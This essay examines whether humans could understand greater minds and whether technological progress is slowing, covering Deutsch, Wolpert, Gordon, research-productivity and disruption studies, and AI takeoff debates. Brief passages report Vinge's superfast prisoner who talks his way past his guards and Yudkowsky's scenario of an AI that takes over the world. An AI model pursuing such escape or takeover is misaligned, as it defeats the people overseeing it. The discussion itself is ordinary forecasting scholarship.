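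Even if we knew the machine's physical limits, we would know very little about what it was doing. The figure of 10⁴⁷ bits would be the same whatever it computed. Similarly, a beginner playing a chess grandmaster knows every rule the grandmaster has to obey and can confidently predict who will win, but cannot predict the next move. Afterwards, the grandmaster may be able to explain the move in terms the beginner can follow. A goldfish could neither list the rules nor follow the explanation. "Understanding a greater mind" might therefore mean at least three things: knowing its limits, predicting its actions, or following its reasons once it gives them. Naam shows that people can do the first. Vinge could accept all of Naam's calculations and still expect us to fail at the other two.

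Naam also suggested that if history has contained a singularity, it was the evolution of complex symbolic reasoning. He wrote that Homo sapiens before that point could not have understood our lives at all, whereas we can understand more about what might happen ten million years from now than they could have understood about life a few tens of thousands of years ahead. But if early humans lacked only teachers, as Vinding presumes, they could have learned to understand our lives, which makes them more like Mark Twain than like goldfish. People who fail to understand some future mind might likewise lack only the right teacher.

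### Deutsch's argument from universality

Neither Hanson nor Naam gave a reason why there could be no further step above abstract thought. David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, tried to give one in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). His argument rests on universality, the claimed ability of a mind or machine to compute or explain anything that can be computed or explained, given enough time and memory.

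He starts with computers. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one at a time, following a fixed table of rules. The table determines what the machine does, such as adding numbers or sorting names. Turing proved that one such machine can imitate any other, step by step, by reading a description of it from the tape. Nearly every modern computer is universal in this sense, except that its memory is finite, so a cheap laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough storage and time.

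Deutsch argued in 1985 that a universal computer of the right kind could simulate any finite physical system. A brain is such a system, so a computer could do whatever a brain does. The reverse also holds, because a person with enough paper and patience can carry out any program by hand. In the interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asked him why AI would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch answered that all limits on our hardware come down to speed and memory, and that people can add to both. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. He gave the same answer to the suggestion that some minds might have special hardware for love or mathematical insight. Such hardware would only send signals to the rest of the brain, so an artificial part that sent the same signals would do the same job.

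Deutsch distinguishes explaining from computing. He considers an explanation good if it is hard to change without spoiling it. The ancient Greeks said that winter came because the goddess Persephone spent part of each year in the underworld. A storyteller could put a different goddess in a different place and explain winter just as well. In the modern explanation, the Earth's axis tilts, so each hemisphere leans away from the Sun for part of the year. Changing the tilt in that account would change what it predicts, including that Australia has summer in January. Deutsch thinks that humans are universal explainers, meaning they can create any explanation that any being could create. He thinks an AI with general intelligence would be one too, and that no other animal is.

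He also thinks that universality tends to arrive in one jump. A small electrical circuit shows why this can happen. Suppose a circuit has two inputs and one output, each either on or off. There are four combinations of inputs, and the output can be on or off for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. An AND gate turns its output on only if both inputs are on, and an OR gate does so if at least one is. Any number of these gates wired together can produce only four of the sixteen rules. Adding a NOT gate, which reverses its input, makes it possible to produce all sixteen, along with every possible rule for circuits with more inputs. A fourth kind of gate could then add no new rules. Deutsch gives historical examples of the same pattern. Roman numerals, for instance, needed new symbols for ever larger numbers, while ten digits whose value depends on their position can represent any whole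 number.

If explaining works like this, humans went from the limited repertoire of animals to a complete one, which nobody can improve on, so that step could not be repeated. Every future mind would have the same complete repertoire as humans, unlike Vinge's dog.

The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested the opposite. Just as a chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory, he said, there may be aspects of reality beyond our brains. Deutsch replies that if Rees means our brains are too slow or too small, computers can help, as pencil and paper already do. If Rees means that no such help would be enough, he is claiming that part of the world cannot be explained, and Deutsch regards that as an appeal to the supernatural.

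### Where the argument has gaps

The second half of the dilemma skips a step, because a world could be explicable without being explicable to us. In a review with the same title as Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Barnum (2012) summarizes Deutsch as arguing that all regularities in nature have explanations and that problems are therefore solvable. Barnum admires the book but calls its conclusions "often sweeping". The conclusion that problems are solvable follows only if humans can reach every explanation, which Rees doubted.

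Universal hardware cannot close that gap. Deutsch told Patel that an ape could in principle run a fully human intellect if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. So the ape's hardware is also good enough, but it lacks the program. An ape "could" understand quantum theory only after somebody had replaced its mind with a human one. If humans "could" understand everything only in that sense, Rees would have no reason to disagree.

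Deutsch answers that people can reprogram themselves by learning. He mentioned relatives who had to flee to a foreign country and soon spoke languages they had never wanted to speak. Apes do nothing comparable. This difference is real, but it does not establish that learning can take a human mind to any possible idea. Mathematicians can prove that the three gates produce all sixteen rules because they can list every rule and check it, whereas nobody has a list of all possible explanations to check humans against.

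The claim that universality came in one jump is open to similar doubts. Patel described a cat that worked out how to open a door by leaping onto the handle, and suggested that it had limited creativity. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for coping with unfamiliar surroundings, and that this involves no creativity, since the next cat in the same situation would do the same. He may be right, but if every clever act by an animal counts as instinct, it is hard to see what evidence could reveal a stage in between. He is more cautious in the book, where he "tentatively" assumes that explaining, consciousness and similar abilities arrived together, because he knows of no good argument that they come at different levels.

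Patel also raised differences among people, citing an American survey in which more than a fifth of adults scored at the lowest level of literacy and could not, for example, add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, such differences are in people's software, meaning what they have learned and what they want to learn. Patel objected that identical twins raised apart get very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch thought some unmeasured cause, such as the way adults respond to a child's appearance, could explain this. Whatever the cause, people who share the same range in principle differ enormously in what they achieve in a lifetime, and a machine that shared that range could still differ from all of us by much more.

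### A second of machine time

Speed shows how large such a difference could be. If a machine did 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, a person doing the same operations by hand, one every second without stopping, would need about 32 million years to follow one second of its thinking, since a year has about 31.5 million seconds. The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022. Following one second of their operations would take the person about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

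Turing's proof still holds in this example, since the person could do every step, but it assumes unlimited time and memory, which the person lacks. Deutsch accepts these limits. He told Patel that we could not solve many cases of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) in the age of the universe. His remedy is for us to use the fast machine ourselves.

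That remedy works well for arithmetic, since someone who multiplies two large numbers on a calculator understands the answer without having done the work. It works less well when the machine does the thinking that understanding consists of. The person in the example might complete every step correctly after 32 million years and still not know what the machine had been thinking about, just as someone could accurately copy a book in a language they don't know. If the machine instead became part of the person's mind, the combined mind might understand everything. But it would be one of the greater minds in question, and might be unable to explain its thoughts to anyone who had not joined it.

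A better reply for a defender of universality is that understanding something rarely requires following every step. Anyone can understand why a car tyre gets harder on a hot day without tracking the more than 10²⁴ molecules of air inside it. The molecules move faster, so they hit the rubber harder and more often. If the machine's 10¹⁵ operations had an equally short explanation, the machine could give it to us in a sentence.

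Some reasons may have no short version. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer check them. Mathematicians understand the strategy but have never found a proof short enough to check comfortably by hand. A greater mind might produce many results like this, with an outline people can follow but details they have to take on trust.

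An explanation of a greater mind may also come too late to be useful. In *Re: The Singularity*, another contributor to the mailing list where Hanson had posted argued that people could understand a superintelligence in principle and eventually in detail, but that the detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time it came, explaining only the superintelligence's past behaviour. The writer compared this to an old computer chip trying to crack codes that a much newer chip changed every day.

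Even if Deutsch is right that no mind can be qualitatively higher than ours, the practical gap could be huge. Vinge had imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his guards, and thought the prisoner would soon talk his way free. At that speed, a thousand years of thinking takes about nine hours of the guards' time. The prisoner would have only weak superhumanity, the kind that universality allows, and he would still have to wait for experiments and for other people. But universality limits only the kinds of thought that are possible, not how much a mind can do with them.

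### Are language and mathematics too narrow?

The fullest case against universality came after Deutsch's book. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022, revised 2024), David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that human thought may capture only a small part of reality. He begins with evolution. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given our ancestors only as much intelligence as they needed to live on the African savanna. If understanding all of reality takes abilities that were useless there, we should not expect to have them.

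He adds a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Every other species we can judge lacks the abilities needed to understand reality fully. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if something has been true in all n cases so far, the chance that it will be true in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With a billion species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion. But the rule is meant for cases that are alike as far as anyone knows, and humans are plainly unlike the rest. Wolpert counts the other species as deficient because they cannot understand human science, which means humans were singled out by their science rather than drawn at random. The same calculation would have given odds of a billion to one against any species ever developing physics.

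In his most original argument, Wolpert suggests that we may find only one kind of mathematics because we cannot conceive of any other. Every proof ever written is a finite series of statements, each a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and human language has the same form. Some writers consider it a lucky accident that our way of talking can also express the laws of nature. Wolpert compares them to an ant that can describe the world only in scent trails and congratulates itself that scent trails are just what the world requires.

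There are problems that no ordinary computer can solve. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Mathematicians can imagine an "oracle", a device that gives the right answer to that question. A computer with this oracle could solve problems that ours cannot, but it could not tell which computers with the same oracle would stop. That would take a second, stronger oracle, and so on without end. Deutsch's universal computer has no oracle, so it is at the lowest level of this hierarchy.

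Wolpert is more interested in gaps we could not describe at all. A paramecium, a single-celled pond organism, cannot ask a question or even conceive of one. He asks whether understanding reality requires other ideas, equally basic, that we can never have. Books and computers have greatly enlarged our original abilities, but he is not sure they have ever added a new kind of ability. If they have not, the gap between humans and other animals, which seems vast to us, might be tiny compared with what is possible.

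A defender of universality can answer that strings of symbols are much less like scent trails than Wolpert suggests. A sentence can describe an ant's trail, but not the other way round. Finite strings can also describe infinite things, as when a one-line formula determines all the endless digits of pi. Wolpert himself describes proofs with infinitely many steps in ordinary English. He replies that such descriptions only refer to infinite structures, and that our minds cannot take in the structures themselves. That is true, but we understand a good deal about pi even though we can only refer to it in this way.

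Pointing does have a limit, because almost every real number has no finite description in any given language. The finite strings can be put in a numbered list, and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the real numbers cannot. Whether this matters for greater minds depends on physics. If the laws of nature allow a mind to hold and use infinitely many digits, or to build an oracle, then some minds could be above ours in the sense that Deutsch rules out. Otherwise, every possible mind has to work with finite records, as we do. Nobody has built a device that can compute more than a Turing machine could, and no experiment has measured anything to infinitely many digits. This favours Deutsch on computation, but it leaves open whether human minds can find every explanation that a finite record could hold.

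Wolpert sees that his argument applies to itself, since his essay is also a finite string of symbols and may therefore be incomplete. He does not think this is a reason to reject it, just as mathematicians still trust their theorems even though they cannot prove that mathematics is free of contradictions. He also thinks that people may one day be able to test the argument. He expects humans to have biological or artificial successors with far greater abilities within 50 to 100 years, and he proposes asking them whether there are things we can never conceive of.

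Their answer might be hard to use. If they said yes and gave an example we could understand, the example would be wrong. If we could not understand it, we would have to decide whether it was beyond human thought, too long for a human life, or nonsense. The best evidence would be a long record of correct predictions based on an idea that no one could learn, even from the best teacher. Even then, Deutsch could say the students had needed more time.

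## One-time inventions and harder ideas (from 2012)

Even if human understanding has no upper limit, useful inventions could still run out. Horgan had mostly left applied science out of his forecast, but the economist Robert Gordon made a similar argument about the inventions behind modern living standards in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012). He pointed out that there had been almost no growth before 1750, though economists since the 1950s had assumed it would continue for ever. In Britain, income per person was about $1,150 a year in 1300 (in 2005 prices) and took five centuries to triple. In the United States, it doubled between 1929 and 1957, and again by 1988. Gordon suggested that the rapid growth since 1750 could be a unique episode.

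He credited most of it to inventions made between 1870 and 1900, above all electricity, the internal combustion engine, and running water with indoor plumbing. Spin-offs such as air conditioning and motorways extended their effects until about 1970. American output per hour of work grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1891 to 1972, then by 1.4 percent a year until 1996. Computers and the internet raised the rate to 2.5 percent for only eight years before it fell to 1.3 percent.

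Gordon explained the slowdown by saying that many improvements "could only happen once". Until about 1830, people and goods moved no faster than a horse or a sailing ship. By 1958 the Boeing 707 carried passengers at 550 miles per hour, and airliners now fly slightly slower to save fuel. Indoor temperatures, which once swung from freezing in winter to stifling in summer, settled at 72°F (22°C) year-round. The United States went from 75 percent rural to 80 percent urban. In 1885 the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water, a chore that running water later eliminated.

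### Ceilings and stalls

Some of these measures are bounded. The urban share of a population cannot exceed 100 percent, so a country that has gone from 25 to 80 percent has at most 20 points left to gain. The weight of water that people carry home cannot fall below zero. Indoor temperature has no such numerical limit, but people are comfortable only within a narrow range, and a better heater adds little once a room is in that range. Gordon (2016), in *The end of economic growth*, adds that no American home had electric wiring in 1880 and nearly all urban homes had it by 1940, a change that also cannot be repeated.

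Travel speed stalled before reaching a limit. Concorde carried passengers at about 1,350 miles per hour from 1976 to 2003, and the Apollo astronauts reached nearly 25,000. Airlines gave up supersonic flight because it burned too much fuel and made too much noise, problems engineers might yet solve. But passengers care more about travel time than speed, and travel time can't fall below zero. A fast liner of the early twentieth century took about five days to cross the Atlantic, and a jet takes about seven hours. The jet saves some 113 hours, and even an instantaneous crossing would save only seven more. Gordon's example is therefore strong when measured by travel time, though weak when measured by speed.

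Life expectancy is a mixture of the two. In the United States it rose from 45 years in 1870 to 79 by the time Gordon wrote, and it rose three times as fast in the first half of the twentieth century as in the second. Much of the early gain came from preventing infant deaths, which cannot fall below zero. Nobody has shown a similar limit to how long medicine could keep adults alive.

Gordon's forecast of slow growth depended on more than a shortage of inventions. He expected growth in income per person to drop from 1.8 percent a year to 1.4 percent between 2007 and 2027, and attributed the drop to an ageing population and stagnating education levels. He also listed four other "headwinds", including inequality and debt. So even if growth has been as slow as he predicted, that does not show that the best inventions are behind us. Gordon also warned against predicting an end to innovation, and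 recalled that in 1876 the telegraph company Western Union dismissed the telephone as having too many shortcomings.

### The reply from new kinds of invention

The best-known reply came from Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Gordon's own university, Northwestern, who later shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. In a 2013 column for VoxEU, he challenged the claim that inventors had already picked all the low-hanging fruit. One of his main reasons for optimism, according to the blog post *Is technological progress history?* (2013), is that innovation creates new problems that require more innovation to fix. Gordon's own history includes the example of horses, which once left 5 to 10 tons of manure a day on every square mile of an American city. Cars got rid of the manure but produced smog, so engineers had to invent the catalytic converter.

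This shows that inventors will always have work, but not that the work will make people much better off. A catalytic converter mostly removes a harm that the car introduced. Mokyr has a better argument in his work on scientific instruments, where he points out that new tools let scientists find things they could not have looked for before. Better microscopes, for example, helped nineteenth-century researchers show that germs cause disease, so a refinement in lenses made a zero-to-one step in medicine possible.

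Mokyr also doubted that headwinds would be decisive. In *The Next Age of Invention* (2016), he argued that the twentieth century probably had just as many, including two world wars and the Great Depression. Yet American growth was fastest in the middle of that century.

Gordon's examples also have a selection problem, because a list of completed improvements cannot show how many others have yet to start. In 1870, for example, nobody kept a record of how many calculations a machine could do in a second. Dickerson made much the same objection to Stent.

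Gordon answers that the newer kinds of invention have mattered less. He asks audiences whether they would rather keep running water and indoor toilets but lose everything invented since 2002, or keep the new inventions and carry their water in from outside. Nearly everyone keeps the toilet. The choice is less informative than it looks, because it compares an invention that people had been improving for a century with ten years of consumer electronics. It also measures how badly people would miss something, and they would miss food more than either, though farming is some 11,000 years old. Gordon's better argument is that the new industries are small. Americans' total spending on electronic entertainment, communications and information technology was only about 7 percent of the economy in 2014, so even very fast progress there had a limited effect on the rest.

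Gordon might also have judged too early. Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, but American productivity did not surge until the 1920s, after manufacturers had rebuilt their factories around electric motors. The economist Paul David used this case to argue that a large invention can take decades to raise productivity. Gordon accepts the history, but he dates the computer revolution from about 1960, which would give it more than fifty years by 2012. Dating it from the spread of the web in the mid-1990s would give it fewer than twenty.

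### How much physical headroom is left

Airlines stopped flying faster because of cost, but physics limits some technologies. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding gives the examples of electric motors and pumps, which already turn about 90 percent of the energy they receive into useful work. A perfect motor would do only about 11 percent more work with the same electricity. The best solar panels convert over 40 percent of the light that reaches them into electricity, so they could never become more than two and a half times as efficient. Messages already travel at or near the speed of light, and light can reach the far side of the Earth in about a fifteenth of a second.

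Other common technologies are much further from their limits. A heat pump warms a house by moving heat in from outside, and engineers rate it by its coefficient of performance, the heat it delivers divided by the electricity it uses. Today's machines achieve about 4. The theoretical maximum is the indoor temperature in kelvin divided by the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. When it is 20°C (293 K) indoors and 10°C outside, the maximum is 293 ÷ 10, or about 30, which leaves room for a sevenfold improvement. At −10°C outside, the maximum is only about 10.

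Rock crushing could be improved even more. Mines use large amounts of energy to break up ore, but only about 1 percent of it splits the rock, so in theory the same job could take a hundredth of the energy. A typical field of crops turns about 0.1 percent of the sunlight it receives into food.

Either side could pick examples to suit its case, and even a complete list of efficiencies would not settle the question, because efficiency is only one measure of a technology. The Atlantic telegraph cable of 1858 carried well under one bit (a single yes-or-no choice) per second, while the Dunant cable, which opened in 2021, can carry about 250 trillion. Capacity has grown more than a million billion times, even though signals in both cables are limited by the speed of light. Likewise, even when a motor can hardly be made more efficient, people can still invent new machines that use it.

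Calculations of ultimate limits can support either side too. Vinding quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that the best possible one-kilogram computer could do about 10⁵¹ operations a second, roughly 10⁴⁰ times as many as the computers of his day. If computers doubled in power every two years, they would reach that limit within about 250 years. Vinding also cites the physicist Tom Murphy, who points out that if energy use grows 2.3 percent a year, it rises tenfold every century. In less than 350 years, people would have to cover all the land on Earth with solar panels to meet demand.

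Vinding concludes that growth at today's rates must end fairly soon, and on these assumptions he is right. But there is a lot of room left, and it would run out quickly only because the growth is exponential. An improvement of forty powers of ten in computing would far exceed everything engineers have achieved so far. The limits therefore rule out endless growth at a fixed percentage, but they don't rule out another very large capability jump before that growth ends.

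### More researchers for the same growth

Progress may become harder long before it reaches any physical limit. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tests this by comparing the rate of progress in several fields with the amount of research behind it. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of some result, such as crop yields, divided by the effective number of researchers. That number is research spending divided by a typical researcher's wage, which gives the number of people the money could have hired (Clancy, *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*).

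Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The growth rate stayed at around 35 percent a year for decades, but maintaining it eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Each researcher's productivity therefore halved about every ten years over roughly four decades.

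Crops are useful for such comparisons because an ear of corn is much the same product as it was fifty years ago. Corn and soybean yields kept rising at a steady rate, while research on them grew more than 20-fold counting only plant breeding and genetics, or about 6-fold including work on things like fertilizers and pesticides. Cotton and wheat were partial exceptions, because for long periods roughly constant research on them produced roughly constant yield growth. In medicine, years of life saved per clinical trial sometimes held steady or rose, mostly before 1990, but fell over the long run.

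Clancy considers the objection that researchers had other aims, such as crops that survive drought or need less pesticide. This would explain the whole result for corn only if the share of research aimed at higher yields had fallen by 83 to 95 percent, which he finds hard to believe. Another objection is that we shouldn't expect a constant number of researchers to produce constant percentage growth. A cook who invents one recipe a year increases a collection of ten recipes by 10 percent and a collection of a hundred by 1 percent, without getting worse at cooking. Clancy replies that in the growth models Bloom and colleagues were testing, a constant number of researchers does produce constant percentage growth, because researchers get better tools as the economy grows.

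That is a fair defence of the test, but whether later gains are smaller still depends on the measure. In percentage terms, research productivity in chips fell to an eighteenth of its starting level over 43 years. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rises about three-million-fold in that time. Even after dividing by the 18-fold rise in researchers, each researcher at the end was adding more than 100,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as a researcher at the start. Each doubling took more work than the last, but it also added as many transistors as all the earlier ones combined.

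The main recent challenge concerns what Bloom and colleagues inferred from slow economy-wide growth. Research spending has risen much faster than output, but new ideas are only one cause of growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) therefore used American census data on firms from 1977 to 2021 to ask separately whether research still produced as many patents and whether patents were still associated with higher productivity.

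They found that patents and breakthrough patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research both rose between 1977 and 2017. Within a given firm, a 10 percent increase in research spending was associated with about 2.6 percent more patents at the start of the period and 4.8 percent more at the end. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken, but the part of that growth not explained by patents declined. Possible reasons include changes in regulation and firms learning less from one another's ideas.

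The study implies that national growth figures are a poor measure of how hard ideas are to find, but it does not overturn the results for chips or corn, which came from the technologies themselves. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that many ideas are never patented, and that these might matter more for growth and be getting scarcer. Even by the higher of their two figures, a firm that doubles its research gets only about 40 percent more patents. As of 2026, economists agree that research effort has risen much faster than productivity but still dispute how much of the gap a growing shortage of ideas explains.

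### Whether research has become less disruptive

None of these studies can distinguish a new kind of idea from an improvement to an old one. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) came closer in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, using citations in about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reasoned that if a discovery makes earlier work obsolete, later authors will cite the discovery and stop citing the earlier work.

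Their measure, the CD index, uses the later papers that cite a given paper or its references, usually within five years. Let F be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. The index is

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

The index runs from 1, for a paper that completely replaces its predecessors in later citations, to −1, for one that is always cited alongside them. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its references, and two cite only its references, the index is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4.

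Watson and Crick's paper on the double helix scores 0.62 on the CD index. David Baltimore's Nobel-winning paper of 1970 scores −0.55, which would make it strongly consolidating. Yet Baltimore had found an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, when most biologists expected genetic information to pass only from DNA to RNA, and that was a first by any ordinary standard. The index measures how far new work displaces old work, and a zero-to-one step need not displace anything.

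Between 1945 and 2010, the average index fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The average for patents fell similarly from 1980. But the number of highly disruptive papers published each year hardly changed, and the average fell because the number of other papers grew enormously. Even at face value, the result meant only that disruptive work had become a smaller share of research. Park and colleagues doubted that scientists had used up the easy discoveries, since it seemed unlikely that every field would run out of them at about the same rate.

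A paper with no recorded references has B = 0 and R = 0, so its index is F / F, which is 1 as long as anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that the 2023 study had included 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with this perfect score. A bug in the plotting software had left them off the charts of the index's distribution, so nobody had noticed how many there were. Most of those whose records the critics could check had no references listed. In random samples of 100 such papers and 100 such patents, 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references, which the databases had missed. These errors were more common in older records, which made the past look more disruptive than it was. Without the perfect scores, the decline nearly vanished for papers and shrank substantially for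 patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that a decline remained even when they used the critics' statistical model, which allows for papers with no references. The predicted index for papers fell by 0.082 from 1945 to 2010, which they compared with the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). They also objected to the critics' main database. Of 48 papers from the critics' sample that also appeared in the original study's database, 45 had their references properly recorded there.

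The fall of 0.082 is less than a quarter of the 0.36 that the original study reported for the physical sciences, though the comparison with Nobel papers makes it sound large. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the model also adjusts for changes in how researchers publish and cite. The reply is good evidence that some decline remains after the correction, but it does not show one as dramatic as the decline that made the study famous.

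*Nature* published the criticism and the reply together on 12 August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title, which now said only that data errors "can partially drive" the measured decline. In a statement from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Vincent Ginis, who led the critical study, said that almost the entire reported decline disappeared after correction. He added that this did not show science was becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, countered that one in five works in the critics' sample was an editorial, obituary, children's book or other non-research item. The Economist reported both sides in *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* and judged the question unresolved.

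**Longer reference lists.** The index has another weakness that better records would not fix. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, showed that the index falls as the volume of research grows. When authors cite more works, they are more likely to cite at least one of a new paper's predecessors. That turns some F papers into B papers and adds to R, so the index falls even if the discoveries are just as original. According to The Economist, Petersen's later reanalysis found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

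*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Park's group, lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. That count exaggerates the independent support, because many of the studies apply versions of the same index to overlapping databases and could share its faults. The studies that don't rely on citation data are more useful. One analysed the text of American patents and found that by 2010 their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak. Others found declines in the design of cars, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints.

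The inventory also includes exceptions to the decline. AI research became more disruptive after 2014, as did economics papers that used machine learning after 2010. Macher and colleagues, in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023), found that the number of highly disruptive patents had risen since 1980, especially in information technology. Each of the four mobile phone companies studied made its most disruptive phones early on. If disruption is highest when a field is young, as these cases suggest, then a decline within existing fields is weak evidence about total disruption, which also depends on how often new fields open.

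### The best of many draws

Economists have a simple model in which ideas always get harder to find, but later gains may still be larger than earlier ones. Samuel Kortum used a version of it in 1997. In the model, each attempt at an invention draws a random number that represents how good the invention is. People use only the best invention found so far, so a draw matters only if it beats all earlier draws.

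After n draws, the next one has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the best yet, because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the highest. That chance is 1 in 11 after 10 draws and 1 in 1,001 after 1,000. This holds for any smooth distribution of quality, so records become rarer however many good ideas remain.

The size of the improvements, however, depends on the distribution. Three standard ones give very different results:

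- In a uniform distribution, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely and nothing can exceed 1. The expected best of n draws is n / (n + 1).
- An exponential distribution has no ceiling, but high values become rare quickly. If the average is 1, the chance of exceeding a given value falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra unit. The expected best is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.
- In a Pareto distribution, very high values are rare but much less so. With an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1, the chance of exceeding a value x is 1/x², so one draw in a hundred exceeds 10. The expected best is close to the square root of πn.

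| Distribution of ideas | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Gain from 10 to 100 | Gain from 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.081 | 0.009 |
| Exponential | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 | about 2.3 | about 2.3 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 5.7 | 17.7 | 56.1 | about 12 | about 38 |

In each row, the second gain takes ten times as many draws as the first. The second gain is much smaller than the first for the uniform distribution, about the same for the exponential and three times as large for the Pareto. This is because the distributions differ in how far a new record beats the old one. The average new record covers half the distance left to the ceiling in the uniform case. In the exponential case, it beats the old record by 1, however high that was. In this Pareto case, it is twice as good as the old one.

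The model can also represent a zero-to-one step as the first draw, with nothing before it. In the uniform case, the expected value of that draw is 0.5, and all later draws together can add only another 0.5, so the first step is at least as large as everything that follows. In the exponential case, the expected gain from later draws exceeds that of the first by the fourth draw, and in the Pareto case by the fifth. A step is therefore not necessarily the largest gain just because it came first.

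Kortum showed that a Pareto distribution can produce steady percentage growth if the number of researchers keeps growing exponentially. Bloom and colleagues found this pattern. But new records are scarce under all three distributions, so evidence that ideas are harder to find is not enough to show which one is right.

The size of the improvements is more informative. If the total number of draws rose in line with yearly research effort, an 18-fold increase under the Pareto distribution in the table would multiply the best result by about 4. The number of transistors on a chip rose by a factor of millions, which would require a distribution with far more very high values. Corn yields roughly doubled while breeding research rose more than 20-fold, but under the same Pareto distribution they would have more than quadrupled. The comparison is crude, since researchers don't each make a fixed number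 of draws, but it suggests that no single distribution fits every technology.

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, later added the idea that inventions are combinations of existing ingredients. Ten ingredients can be combined in about a thousand ways, and twenty in about a million. If the values of the combinations follow an exponential distribution, the expected best of a thousand is about 7.5 and of a million about 14.4, so doubling the number of ingredients nearly doubles the best result. A new basic discovery can therefore be worth much more than its first use, because each new ingredient doubles the number of possible combinations. But somebody still has to find the good ones, and sixty ingredients give about 10¹⁸ combinations, far more than people could test even with machines to help them.

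Nobody can observe the distribution of undiscovered ideas. Past records give some information about it, but a distribution with a ceiling can look like a Pareto distribution for a long time. Someone who plotted the speed of passenger travel from the first railways to the Boeing 707 would have had little reason to expect it to level off. Transistor counts grew even faster, mostly because engineers kept making transistors smaller, but a silicon transistor cannot be smaller than an atom.

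## Why humans outran chimpanzees, and whether AI could outrun humans in the same way (from 2018)

To judge what a new kind of mind could do, AI forecasters usually turn to the closest example they have, the separation of humans from chimpanzees. The history of chips and crops is little help here. The human and chimpanzee lines split some six or seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards, and only the human line went on to build cities and spacecraft.

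Human and chimpanzee brains differ much less than the two species' achievements do. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, put the human brain at roughly three times the size of a great ape's. Its overall plan is much the same. This contrast is the basis for inferring that a small change to an AI system could also bring a huge gain. Developers can also enlarge their systems far faster than evolution enlarged brains.

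Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) sets out Yudkowsky's version of this inference. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second led to mathematics and nuclear bombs. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as GPT-2. By the same reasoning, developers might repeat that increase several times with ordinary results, then repeat it once more and get an AI that takes over the world.

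Alexander also maps evolution's timeline onto AI's, though he calls the comparison forced. If evolution's story starts 500 million years ago and AI's in 1955, the seven million years since humans and chimpanzees split correspond to about one year of AI research. The result depends on the starting date. Counting from the origin of life, nearly 3.8 billion years ago, the same seven million years correspond to about six weeks. The figures show how sudden the change was, but they can't be used to date anything in AI.

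AI Impacts doubts that more hardware alone could cause a surprising jump in AI ability. If extra hardware brought large gains cheaply, developers would already have bought a lot of it before reaching any given level of ability. A sudden gain would require the opportunity for such cheap gains to appear suddenly, perhaps because someone had found a much better algorithm.

### What evolution was selecting for

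Christiano gave the best-known reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Christiano argues that natural selection was not favouring chimpanzees that were good at technology, science or passing on knowledge. A few simple changes might have made them much better at all three, but selection began to favour such changes only late in the human line, and the abilities then rose quickly. AI developers want useful systems all along, so they should adopt each improvement as it becomes available, and usefulness should rise steadily.

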